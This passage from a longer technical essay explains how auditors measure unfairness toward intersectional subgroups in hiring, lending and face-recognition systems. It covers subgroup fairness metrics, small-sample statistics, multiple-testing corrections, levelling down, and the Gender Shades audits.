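Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, give a milder version. In hiring terms, their example is a Company C that selects 25% of white men, 75% of white women, 75% of Black men and 25% of Black women. Race and sex are unrelated among the applicants, and both marginal ratios are 1.0, but Black women are selected at a third of the rate of Black men.

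These examples prove that marginal parity doesn't guarantee parity among subgroups. They don't show how often real systems behave this way, because the rates are invented.

To rule out gerrymandering, Kearns and colleagues score each subgroup by multiplying its share of the population by the distance between its selection rate and the overall rate. By their definition, a system is fair if no subgroup in a chosen collection scores above some limit. At Company A, the overall rate is 53.5%. Black women are a quarter of the applicants and their selection rate is 11.5 points lower, so they score 0.25 × 0.115, or about 0.029. Women as a whole score 0.5 × 0.045, or about 0.023, and no group scores higher than Black women.

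At Company B, Black women get the same score as several other groups. Their score is 0.25 × 0.07, or 0.0175, and the score for women as a whole is 0.5 × 0.035, also 0.0175. Black applicants as a whole get the same score, and so do white men, because the score doesn't account for the direction of a gap. An auditor who sees only the top score may not realize that two penalties have added up.

The auditor has to choose in advance which subgroups to test. Any system that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of everyone it got wrong, so nobody can demand fairness to every conceivable group. Kearns and colleagues limit the subgroups to those that a simple rule about protected attributes can define, such as "Black and female and over 40".

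They multiply by population share because an auditor can then estimate the resulting score reliably from a reasonable amount of data, even for many groups at once. But with a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of applicants can never trigger a violation, even if the program rejects all of its members. Foulds and colleagues object that a definition inspired by intersectionality should not discount minorities for being small. They accept that someone who cares about total welfare could defend the weighted definition, but they deny that it captures what Black feminists were asking for.

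Molina and Loiseau give an example in which weighting by group size leaves a large change undetected. One group makes up 1% of the population, and 990 others make up 0.1% each. At first the system accepts everyone in the larger group and half of each small one. It then changes to accept everyone in 495 of the small groups and nobody in the other 495. For the small groups, which make up 99% of the population, the distance from the average acceptance rate grows about a hundredfold. The worst weighted score stays at 0.00495 because it still comes from the 1% group. An auditor could catch the change by treating the 495 rejected groups as one group, but only if the collection includes a rule that picks them out together.

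### Why the worst subgroup is hard to find

An auditor can compute every subgroup's score when there are only a handful of attributes. But the number of groups grows even faster than in Kong's count, because the rule defining a group can require an attribute, exclude it, or leave it open. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give 3<sup>20</sup> possible groups, about 3.5 billion.

Auditors are unlikely to find a general shortcut that spares them from checking subgroups one by one. Kearns and colleagues showed this by proving that the auditor's task is equivalent to a known problem called *weak agnostic learning*. In that problem, no simple rule fits the data perfectly, and the goal is to find a simple rule that still predicts a little better than a coin toss.

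Finding an unfairly treated group is the same as finding a rule that predicts a program's decisions. In the simplest case, the program accepts half of all applicants. Suppose someone guesses "rejected" for every Black woman and "accepted" for everyone else. They will be right more than half the time if and only if the program rejects Black women more often than average.

Learning theorists had already shown that this search is hard, even for rules as simple as "Black and female and over 40". Under the standard assumptions of complexity theory, no algorithm can finish it on every dataset in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The search can take too long even when the auditor has plenty of data. This is a worst-case result, and on real datasets ordinary machine-learning methods often find good rules quickly. But when such a method finds no unfairly treated group,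 the auditor doesn't know whether none exists or the method missed one.

Kearns and colleagues also used the equivalence to train fairer systems, by setting up a game between two programs that they call the Learner and the Auditor. In each round:

1. The Learner picks the classifier with the lowest total of prediction errors and fairness penalties so far.
2. The Auditor searches for the subgroup that the Learner's classifiers have treated worst.
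3. If that subgroup's score is over the limit, the Auditor adds a penalty for it, which the Learner has to take into account from then on.

The final system picks at random from all the rounds' classifiers for each applicant, so two identical applicants can get different answers. The researchers proved that one version of the game gets close to the most accurate fair system in a reasonable number of rounds if both players can solve their search problems perfectly. On real data, they ran a simpler version with a weaker guarantee and used ordinary regression for the searches.

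They tested it on records of 1,994 US communities, predicting which ones were among the 30% with the most violent crime. The 18 protected attributes included the racial makeup of the residents and of the police. Labeling every community low-crime would be wrong 30% of the time. The most accurate system was wrong about 12% of the time and had an unfairness score of 0.025, calculated from false alarms, meaning low-crime communities labeled high-crime. That score is equivalent to a 10-point gap in the false alarm rate for a set of low-crime communities making up a quarter of the data. Eliminating the unfairness raised the error rate to about 21%, and there were many possible compromises between error and unfairness.

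This is some evidence that ordinary methods can produce unintended subgroup unfairness. But the subgroups were sets of towns and cities rather than people, and the researchers measured both error and unfairness on the training data.

### Measures of subgroup unfairness

The simplest measures compare the best-treated and worst-treated subgroups. The *worst-case gap* is the difference between their rates, and the *worst-case ratio* is the lower rate divided by the higher. Neither accounts for group size. The gap suits questions about how many people lose out, and the ratio extends the four-fifths rule to subgroups.

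Foulds and colleagues propose *differential fairness*, which puts the worst-case ratio on a logarithmic scale and applies it to every possible outcome. A system is ε-differentially fair if, for any outcome and any two subgroups, the ratio of their chances of that outcome lies between e<sup>−ε</sup> and e<sup>ε</sup>. Perfect equality gives ε = 0, and a ratio of 0.8 gives ε = 0.22. The idea comes from differential privacy, which limits what data reveal about individuals. Similarly, if ε is small, learning that a person got a loan reveals little about that person's race or sex.

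Differential fairness is stricter than the four-fifths rule because it also compares rejection rates. A company that interviews 98% of white men and 96% of Black women has an impact ratio of 0.98, but it rejects Black women twice as often as white men, which gives an ε of 0.69. Whether that matters depends on what rejection means for the applicants. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that other researchers have extended the definition from selection rates to error rates such as false positives.

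Foulds and colleagues proved that if a system is ε-differentially fair to the smallest subgroups, it is at least as fair to women as a whole, Black people as a whole, and any other group defined by fewer attributes. This is because a larger group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates, so it must lie within their range. But fairness on each attribute separately does not guarantee fairness to the subgroups, as the Company C example shows.

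Marginal figures can even point the wrong way. In one of their examples, which borrows its numbers from a study of kidney stone treatments, a university admits these shares of its applicants:

| | Gender A | Gender B |
|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 93% | 87% |
| Race 2 | 73% | 69% |
| Everyone | 78% | 83% |

Within each race, applicants of gender A are admitted at higher rates, but applicants of gender B are admitted at higher rates overall because most of them belong to race 1, which has the higher admission rates. This is Simpson's paradox. An auditor who looks only at gender will wrongly conclude that the university disadvantages gender A. The value of ε is 0.23 for gender alone, 0.87 for race alone and 1.51 for the combinations.

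*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced *multicalibration*, a standard for predicted probabilities. A lender's predictions are *calibrated* for a group if about 70% of the members given a 70% chance of repaying do repay, and so on for other probabilities. This is weak protection because the predictions can be right for the group on average but wrong for part of it. Suppose that 40% of Black women in a town repay, and the lender gives each a 40% chance. The predictions are calibrated for Black women, but if 80% of those with steady jobs repay, the lender has badly underrated them. Multicalibration requires calibration for every sufficiently large group that a chosen class of simple computations can identify, so the lender would also have to be right about Black women with steady jobs.

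Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that developers can correct an existing predictor in this way with essentially no loss of accuracy, although finding the groups that need correcting is again as hard as weak agnostic learning. They also explain why they don't demand equal error rates. For example, a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain every day and another city 20%, and it rains on exactly those shares of days. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but on dry days the first city still has a much higher predicted chance of rain than the second, and its mayor might complain about losing tourists.

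Multicalibration addresses only unfairness that arises when a model learns from the data. If racism has left Black women with less money and so less able to repay, an accurate lender will turn more of them down. Like Kong, Foulds and colleagues object that differences in "merit" or "risk" are often themselves products of oppression. Requiring accuracy for every subgroup is reasonable for face-matching software, where the harm comes from mistakes, but less adequate in hiring or lending, where a correct prediction can prolong an old injustice.

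*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) compares two pools of people, such as those a program selected and those it rejected. The *maximum subgroup discrepancy* is the largest difference between any subgroup's shares of the two pools. At Company A, Black women make up 42 of the 214 people selected (20%) and 58 of the 186 rejected (31%), a discrepancy of almost 12 percentage points. The same method can find who is missing from training data by comparing it with a census. The software toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025) calculates the discrepancy and identifies the subgroup where it occurs.

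The amount of data this method needs grows in proportion to the number of attributes, while for most other ways of comparing two whole populations it grows exponentially. By a formula that Němeček and colleagues proved in 2025, about 78,000 people in each pool are enough with ten yes-or-no attributes, and about 142,000 with twenty, for 95% confidence that the true discrepancy is no more than five points above the measured one.

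*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) proves that a subgroup's discrepancy is always its score under Kearns's definition divided by a constant, the share of people selected times the share rejected. Because this constant is the same for every subgroup, the same subgroup always scores worst on both measures, and the objection about small minorities applies to both. If a company selects half its applicants but rejects every member of a group that makes up 1% of the applicants, that group's discrepancy is only 2 points, well within the five-point margin.

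This is how the measures that use selection rates compare the three companies:

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal impact ratio (both attributes) | 0.845 | 0.876 | 1.00 |
| Worst-case gap | 18 points | 14 points | 50 points |
| Worst-case ratio | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Differential fairness (ε) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Kearns's weighted score | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.063 |
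| Maximum subgroup discrepancy | 0.116 | 0.070 | 0.250 |

All the subgroup measures rank the companies the same way, with C worst and B best, because the subgroups are the same size. The marginal ratios make C look best. Multicalibration isn't in the table because it depends on how well each applicant would have done the job, which selection rates don't measure.

### When marginal figures are enough

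Multiplying the two marginal ratios gives 0.71 for Company A and 0.77 for Company B, close to their true worst-case ratios of 0.70 and 0.77. For Company C, it gives 1.00, but the true ratio is 0.33.

Molina and Loiseau found that combined disparity can be calculated exactly from single-attribute results if the protected attributes are unrelated to one another, both among all applicants and among those who get the outcome in question. Company C meets the first condition, since equal numbers of each subgroup apply. It doesn't meet the second, because three-quarters of the women it selects are white and three-quarters of the men it selects are Black, so the program has created a link between race and sex among the people selected.

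When both conditions hold, marginal fairness limits subgroup unfairness, but the limit loosens with each added attribute. Two marginal ratios of 0.9 guarantee a worst-case ratio of 0.81, and five guarantee only 0.59. Molina and Loiseau say that real data almost never meet the conditions exactly, so they derived a more general bound. It adds an allowance for how closely the attributes are related and covers most, but not all, comparisons between people. An auditor can estimate that allowance from the whole dataset without needing many members of each subgroup.

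They tested this on 1990 US census records of about 2.5 million people, using a program that predicted poverty. They tried 12 sets of eight attributes, including sex, being Hispanic and not speaking English at home. They acknowledge that the general bound was too loose to be much use. The shortcut of multiplying marginal ratios was, on average, reasonably close to the true worst case, and it improved when they merged closely related attributes wherever there was enough data. The shortcut gives a sensible estimate for an auditor with many attributes and few records, but it comes with no guarantee for any particular system.

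How often single-attribute tests miss something serious seems to depend on the dataset and the classifier. Molina and Loiseau cite later experiments by Kearns's group in which marginal and subgroup unfairness were sometimes unrelated, sometimes correlated and sometimes equal, depending on both. Tests of commercial face software have found larger gaps for subgroups than the separate gaps for gender and skin tone would predict.

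Foulds and colleagues found large subgroup differences in ordinary classifiers. On US census data, one subgroup's chance of some outcome was about eight times another's. Training for differential fairness reduced this to about five times and lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 81.1%. On records of criminal defendants, the same training reduced the ratio from about 2.5 to 1.2 and accuracy from 70.0% to 68.6%. But large subgroup differences may also show up in the rates for each attribute alone, so these results don't show how often a single-attribute audit would have passed these classifiers.

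### A search that can prove its answer

An auditor who wants to certify a system needs to know that the search didn't overlook a worse-treated group. In 2026 Němeček and colleagues offered a way to be sure, using *mixed-integer optimization*, a general method for finding the best solution to a problem in which some of the choices are whole numbers. Here each choice is a yes or no on whether to include a term such as "female", "Black" or "over 40" in the description of the group. The software can rule out whole sets of combinations without trying each one, by showing that none of them describes a group treated worse than the worst found so far. Once it has ruled out all the other combinations, it has proved that the group it found is the worst treated.

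They tested the method on five sets of 2018 California census survey data, looking for bias in the recorded outcomes themselves. One set had 12 protected attributes and 56 million possible subgroups. For groups with simple descriptions such as "Black and female", the software found the worst group in every set and proved it was the worst.

They also compared the new method with GerryFair, the program that Kearns and colleagues released, which searches a broader class of groups defined by weighted sums of attributes. In that class, the new method could not prove its answers within its time limit of just under three hours, but it consistently found groups with notably more unfairness than GerryFair had found, and even five minutes could be enough to do so. An auditor relying on GerryFair might therefore certify an unfair system as fair.

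The same search can help train a system. The developer trains a classifier, finds the worst-treated subgroup, adds a rule protecting it, and repeats until no subgroup exceeds the unfairness limit. This never took more than 47 rules, even with millions of possible subgroups, and accuracy fell only modestly. On new data, unfairness rose slightly above the limit but mostly stayed within 1.5 times it.

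The problem has been proven hard, and the method's search can still take exponentially long on some datasets. Training with it is practical only for fairly simple models. The method also needs a measure that the software can express in linear terms. Kearns's weighted score and the maximum subgroup discrepancy qualify, but ratios do not. The software can therefore prove which group is worst by a measure that gives less weight to small groups, yet fail to report a tiny group with a much lower selection rate.

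## How small groups limit what an audit can show

The selection rates at the invented Companies A, B and C were exact by assumption. An auditor of a real program sees a limited number of applicants, so chance raises some groups' rates and lowers others', with larger effects in smaller groups.

Suppose an auditor divides the records of 10,000 applicants by two genders, five races, four age bands and three income bands. This makes 120 subgroups of about 83 people each, assuming equal sizes, which real subgroups don't have. Suppose the program selects applicants by coin toss. The highest subgroup selection rate will typically be around 64% and the lowest around 36%. The worst-case ratio is then about 0.56, well below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule, even though the program treats everyone identically.

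Auditors use significance tests to avoid mistaking chance gaps for real ones. They calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as big as the one they found, and call the gap significant if the answer is under 5%. But even if no real gaps exist, 120 tests at the 5% level will produce six false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.8%.

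Auditors with small groups also miss real gaps. Company A's program selected 60% of white men and 42% of Black women. With n people in each group, the test statistic is

z = (0.60 − 0.42) / √(0.51 × 0.49 × 2/n),

where 0.51 is the selection rate for the two groups together. The denominator is the *standard error*, the typical size of a gap that chance produces, and a z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. With 100 people in each group, z is about 2.5. With 50 it is about 1.8, so the auditor reports no significant difference, although the rates haven't changed.

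This is what an auditor can expect if the true rates are 60% and 42% (the last column uses the Bonferroni correction, explained below):

| People in each group | z | 95% confidence interval for the gap | Chance of detecting it, one test | Chance of detecting it, 120 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.8 | −1 to 37 points | 44% | 4% |
| 83 | 2.3 | 3 to 33 points | 64% | 11% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4 to 32 points | 72% | 16% |
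| 200 | 3.6 | 8 to 28 points | 95% | 53% |
| 400 | 5.1 | 11 to 25 points | over 99% | 94% |

Interactions are even harder to establish because they depend on four noisy rates instead of two. With 100 applicants in each subgroup, Company A's 10-point interaction has a standard error of about 10 points, so z is about 1. The same interaction would need roughly 375 people in each subgroup to reach significance. An auditor can therefore have enough data to show that Black women do worse than white men, but far too little to show that the gap is larger than the sum of the separate race and gender penalties.

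### Confidence intervals and corrections for many tests

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, across repeated samples, 95% of such ranges include the true value. It is more informative than "significant" or "not significant" because it shows how large the gap could be. With 50 people in each group, Black women at Company A might be doing anywhere from one point better than white men to 37 points worse.

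The interval assumes that the applicants are independent of one another and resemble the people the program will evaluate later. The textbook formula also fails in very small groups. If a program rejects all five members of a subgroup, the formula gives an uncertainty of zero. The software toolbox *meval* (2025) uses a different formula for groups of 50 or fewer when it measures how well a model ranks cases.

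Intervals can still produce false alarms, since 120 of them at the 95% level will miss the true value six times on average. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of 120 tests has to meet a threshold of 0.042%, or a z of about 3.5. This limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, however the tests are related. *FairTree* (2026), a method for finding unfairly treated subgroups, uses this correction. However, the stricter threshold makes auditors miss more real gaps. An 18-point gap needs about 60 people in each group to reach significance in a single test, but about 190 after the correction.

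The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, apply it to subgroups as follows:

1. Calculate each subgroup's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the smallest with 5%/120, the next with twice that, the next with three times that, and so on.
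4. Find the last p-value on the list that is within its limit, and flag that subgroup and all those before it.

The procedure keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups to 5%, so an auditor who flags 20 groups should expect about one false alarm. Tang and colleagues' proof assumes that the auditor already knows the standard to compare each group against, and that no group is extremely small. The usual guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, which auditors can't take for granted when subgroups overlap, as Black women and Black women over 40 do.

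Even this less strict correction can miss many violations. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) reports simulations of the correction with several tests and 1,000 people. In one setting where every group was in violation, a newly proposed test detected only 47% of the groups.

Both corrections work only if the auditor counts every test. An auditor who uses software to search millions of combinations and then tests only the worst one has in effect run millions of tests.

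### Pooling information across subgroups

If a program selects 50% of applicants overall but only 36% of some small subgroup, the subgroup's true rate is probably between the two. *Hierarchical models* make this adjustment systematically. They treat the subgroups' true rates as draws from a common distribution and pull each observed rate toward the overall average, more strongly when the group is small.

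In the simplest version, the weight on the subgroup's own rate is τ²/(τ² + s²), where τ is the spread of the true rates and s is the standard error of the subgroup's observed rate. Suppose true rates typically differ from the average by 5 points. For a subgroup of 1,000 with an observed rate of 36%, the weight is about 0.91 and the estimate is 37%. With the same observed rate, the estimate is 44% for a subgroup of 83 and 48% for one of 20.

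*From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), following the statisticians Gelman, Hill and Yajima, notes that separate estimates exaggerate the differences among small groups, which is the case for pooling. Medical statisticians have the same problem when they ask whether a drug works better for some patients than others. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites simulations in which pooling made estimates substantially more accurate on average.

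But a model that improves estimates on average can make the estimate for an unusual group worse. If a program's true selection rate for Black women over 65 is 36%, and there are 20 of them in the data, the model will estimate 48% and the auditor will see nothing wrong. The model can also understate uncertainty. In simulated educational assessments of racial groups within states, *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) found that a standard hierarchical model gave precise but overconfident estimates. A more flexible model gave wider intervals that contained the true value more often, especially in the smallest groups.

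An auditor can pull each subgroup's estimated rate toward the one that its race and sex separately predict, instead of toward the overall average. This is more sensible, but it assumes that interactions between race and sex are usually small. Crenshaw's argument gives reasons to doubt that, so an auditor who uses this method should also report the raw rates.

### Tests that adapt to group size

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses different tests for large and small groups. The method counts the people selected and rejected, inside the subgroup and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses an ordinary test based on the bell curve. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian test, which starts from a *prior*, the rates considered plausible before seeing the data. The default prior is flat. The test updates the prior with the four counts,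 draws many plausible values of the gap in selection rates, and flags the subgroup if the middle 95% of those values excludes zero.

The Bayesian test works without a large sample, but the choice of prior matters most when there are few data. The test can also miss a gap in a small subgroup. If a program rejects half of all applicants, the test flags a subgroup of ten only when at least nine are rejected. If the program rejects 90%, the test can't flag a subgroup with fewer than 35 members, even if all of them are rejected. This is a serious limit in hiring, where employers turn down most applicants.

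Ferrara and colleagues tried the method on census records and on COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, splitting each at random 20 times. A fixed rule that flags any gap above ten points flagged small groups whose intervals included zero and missed a smaller but clearly established gap in a large group. For one small group of defendants, the fixed rule's result changed in about half the splits, while the new method's result stayed the same in all of them. That stability doesn't by itself show that the new method is better, since a test with little chance of detecting anything will also be consistent.

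A statistically significant gap doesn't necessarily matter, either. In a large enough sample, a difference of half a point is significant. Ferrara points out that a gap may also have a legitimate explanation, such as a difference in education.

### Who bears the burden of proof

An auditor who compares raw rates will accuse companies on the basis of noise, but giving small groups less weight, as Kearns's score does, may mean ignoring the people most in need of protection. Himmelreich and colleagues call this difficulty the intersectionality problem.

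That score also discourages data collection. In an example from Himmelreich and colleagues, a system is right 85% of the time overall but only 15% for one group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted score is 0.007. If the company collects more data and the group's share rises to 20%, the score rises to 0.14, so the system looks twenty times less fair even though it treats the group no worse than before.

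Their alternative, a minimum standard such as 70% accuracy for every group, needs a rule for unclear data. If a system is right for a share m of a group's n members, they calculate the range

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n).

An "optimist" presumes the system is fair and fails it only if some group's whole range is below 70%. A "pessimist" presumes it is unfair and passes it only if every group's whole range is above 70%. If the system is right for 12 of a subgroup's 20 members, the range is 42% to 78%, so the optimist passes the system and the pessimist does not.

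Neither rule works well for 120 small subgroups. The optimist will pass systems that serve small groups badly, and a company can make passing easier by not collecting data on them. The pessimist will pass almost nothing. If a system is right 80% of the time for each of 120 subgroups of 83 members, each subgroup has only about a 70% chance of clearing the bar, and the chance that all of them do is practically zero.

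Himmelreich and colleagues tested the worry about data collection on 18 benchmark datasets. As they added data on the worst-placed subgroup, even the optimist's measure tended to rise, because the models improved. But the models improved because they were trained on the added data, so a company that buys finished software and collects more data only to audit it does not get this benefit.

The choice between the rules should probably depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Few people would object to pessimism about software that helps police make arrests, or to optimism about software that recommends films.

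### When training fits noise

Noise also causes problems when developers try to fix a system. A common method is to add a penalty to the training objective for every gap between a subgroup and everyone else. If a subgroup has only five qualified members and the model happens to reject two of them, training will distort the model to accept those two without helping the next qualified person from that subgroup. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), by researchers at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, calls this *fairness overfitting*. The "resolution limit" is the point where uncertainty about a gap exceeds the gap.

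Their measure of unfairness counts only the part of a gap that chance can't plausibly explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. At Company A, the 18-point gap would count as 4 points with 100 people in each group and as zero with 50.

The SAFER training method uses an "evidence gate" to decide when to penalize gaps in acceptance rates. For each subgroup, it calculates how much better the data fit if the subgroup has its own acceptance rate than if it shares everyone else's. The penalty applies if the evidence for a separate rate passes the usual 5% significance cutoff, and shrinks quickly below it. A small extra penalty applies to all groups regardless of the evidence, because training otherwise stalls when gaps get close to the cutoff.

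The researchers compared SAFER with six other methods on five datasets, looking for the most accurate model that at least halved the measured unfairness. They measured accuracy by log loss, where lower is better and a model that gives everyone a 50% chance scores 0.693. SAFER scored best on all five datasets. On census income data, with about 20 training examples per subgroup, it scored 0.383 and the next-best method scored 0.411. On the other four, its lead was under 0.01.

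On the German Credit dataset, the gate kept SAFER from making the model nearly useless to fix gaps that may not have existed. An ordinary model had almost no significant gaps there, about 0.3 on average among 31 subgroups. With SAFER, log loss stayed at about 0.53 even under a fairly heavy fairness penalty. Without the gate, the same penalty raised log loss to 0.69.

These comparisons favor SAFER somewhat because they use the measure of unfairness that it was built to reduce. A test on artificial data is more convincing because the researchers set the gaps themselves. They designed the data so that a model would accept 85% of qualified people in one very large group and ten smaller ones, but only 70% in 24 others. In the smallest groups, an ordinary penalty narrowed the gap by 9.0 points on the training data but only 3.7 points on new data. SAFER narrowed it by 9.8 points on the training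 data and 7.1 points on new data, at a similar log loss. In a related comparison of how much significant unfairness remained, SAFER's advantage was not itself statistically significant.

The researchers acknowledge that, because of the gate, a real harm to a tiny group will usually get little correction. With five qualified members in a subgroup, the 15-point gap passed the significance test in about 9% of runs, compared with 95% when there were 120.

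### How fixes combine

Developers can also rebalance the training data, change how the model is trained, or adjust the finished model's decisions. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) tested such fixes separately and together on seven types of model. It measured the largest gap in error rates between subgroups defined by race and gender.

On artificial data planted with the kinds of bias the fixes were meant to correct, single fixes narrowed the gap by 1.8 points on average and combinations of fixes narrowed it by 3.3. Combinations lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, compared with 0.4 for single fixes.

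They then predicted strokes among 11,160 real patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Only 22% of single fixes and 26% of combinations narrowed the gap. On average, single fixes widened it by 7 points and combinations by 16. The best combination reweighted the training data and then trained several models on balanced samples. It cut the gap from 6.3 points to 1.4 with almost no loss of accuracy.

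This is good evidence that developers should check a fix on their own data before trusting it, but weaker evidence about which fix to use. The test data contained about 350 strokes, perhaps 50 of them among Black women. If the gap was in the rate of missed strokes, the best fix's 4.9-point improvement could reflect a difference of only two or three patients, and the researchers picked that fix from a large number of attempts.

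### Closing a gap by treating people worse

Company A could equalize its rates by selecting 42% of white men instead of 60%, which would close the gap without helping Black women. This is called *levelling down*, and philosophers such as Derek Parfit have discussed it as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Small groups may make levelling down more tempting, because it is easier to make a model perform worse for everyone else than to improve its performance for people about whom there is little data.

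How often fairness methods harm the best-off group without helping the worst-off seems to depend on the task. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) describe earlier studies of image and language models in which this happened. But when they tested eight methods on 44 tasks using tables of data, such as income and credit records, disadvantaged groups usually gained and advantaged groups lost. When they applied the best method only to disadvantaged groups, those groups gained without a loss to the others, and the overall selection rate rose by about one point. Because it selects more people, this approach works for loans but not for an employer with a fixed number of jobs.

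In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to make the audience for each housing ad resemble the pool of eligible users in gender and estimated race. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical ads, with one ad in each pair using the new system. The system reduced the imbalances, but it also cut the number of people who saw the ads by 10% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of the six comparisons they examined closely, both groups lost viewers.

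The ads had budgets of only $20, and the paired ads went to separate audiences, so other advertisers' bids may explain some of the difference. Still, the settlement's terms allow levelling down. They also treat gender and race separately, so Meta could comply without showing the ads to any Black women. Imana and colleagues found that splitting an ad's budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's system did.

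*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes combining equality with a baseline for each group, which rules out levelling down. Himmelreich's minimum standard also helps, because a system can't meet it by performing worse. At the very least, auditors should publish every group's rate before and after a fix, not just the gap between groups.

### Are finely divided audits worthless?

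With 120 subgroups of 83 people each, and a correction for 120 tests, an auditor has an 11% chance of detecting an 18-point gap. A skeptic could call such an audit a waste of time, and that criticism is fair for many of the audits companies could run.

Small subgroups matter less when the gap is very large. If a program selects 60% of one subgroup and 20% of another, about 38 people in each are enough to reach significance even after the correction. Subgroup size also isn't a limit when auditors can run the software on as many invented applications as they like. And auditors don't have to test all 120 subgroups equally. An auditor who names five groups in advance because of their history in the industry needs a z of about 2.6 instead of 3.5. This is a statistical reason to choose groups by social history, in addition to the philosophical one.

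The skeptic's point also weakens the claims of companies that advertise a clean result. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) observes that a clean audit may mean that there is no disparity, that the auditor examined the wrong features, or that the group was too small to reveal a disparity. The printed result looks the same in each case. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in how often a medical program misses a disease, an auditor needs roughly 1,600 people with the disease in each group. If one person in five has the disease, each group must include about 8,000 people.

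A company that wants to claim fairness should have to show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within a tolerable range. If the interval runs from −1 to 37 points, the audit has established neither fairness nor discrimination. The Intesa Sanpaolo researchers recommend calling such a result "unresolved" and publishing the raw gap, the interval, the group's size and the smallest gap the audit could have detected.

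They also recommend looking at how the system makes its decisions, which doesn't require a large sample. For example, it was clear without a significance test that laying off everyone hired after May 1968 would remove all the Black women whom General Motors had hired for production since 1970. The court in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter* treated small numbers as a failure to prove discrimination. A court has to rule for one side, but an auditor can report the result as "unresolved" and ask how the company chose its supervisors.

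## Face recognition tested on labelled photographs

Face recognition is easier to audit than hiring software, because researchers know whose photographs they are testing and can recruit more people from a subgroup if they have too few. The tests below are therefore some of the clearest evidence on whether errors are concentrated among people with particular combinations of attributes.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

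Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman, a simpler task than identifying the person. They first examined two photograph collections that developers used as benchmarks. Lighter-skinned people made up 80% of the first, a US government benchmark, and 86% of the second. Only 4.4% of the people in the first were darker-skinned women, so a program could misclassify all of them and still score above 95%.

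Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers called types I to III lighter and types IV to VI darker. They preferred skin type to race because skin color varies widely within a racial category, countries define the categories differently, and default camera settings suit lighter skin.

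In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. These are the shares of each group that the products assigned to the wrong gender:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
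| All men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| All women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| All lighter-skinned people | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| All darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |

A single-attribute audit would have found large gaps by gender and by skin type, but it would have misdescribed them. Face++ did better on darker-skinned men than on any other group, even though its overall error rate was 16.5% for darker-skinned people and 4.7% for lighter-skinned people. Adding the separate effects of gender and skin type predicts an error rate of 5.9% for darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was almost 29 points higher. This interaction is 13 points for Microsoft and 16 for IBM.

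Skin color may not be the whole cause. Almost all the darker-skinned politicians sat in African parliaments, whose portraits tended to have lower resolution than the European ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the portraits were more consistent. Microsoft's product misclassified 24% of the darker-skinned women and no one else. The comparison included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, too few to establish that their true error rate was zero, but enough to make a true rate of 24% very unlikely. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the products' training data may also have lacked some face shapes or ways of presenting oneself as a woman.

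In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three companies' products on the same portraits in August 2018, after all three had released new versions. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. The companies had not received the image set, so they probably hadn't just tuned their products to the test. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. The contrast suggests that public embarrassment helped, although two companies are a weak control group. All these products are now many years out of date.

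### Searching the police database

British police use face recognition to identify people in pictures from security cameras, phones and doorbells. They compare the pictures with photographs taken of people in custody. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the Police National Database holds about 19 million of these photographs and is searched around 25,000 times a month.

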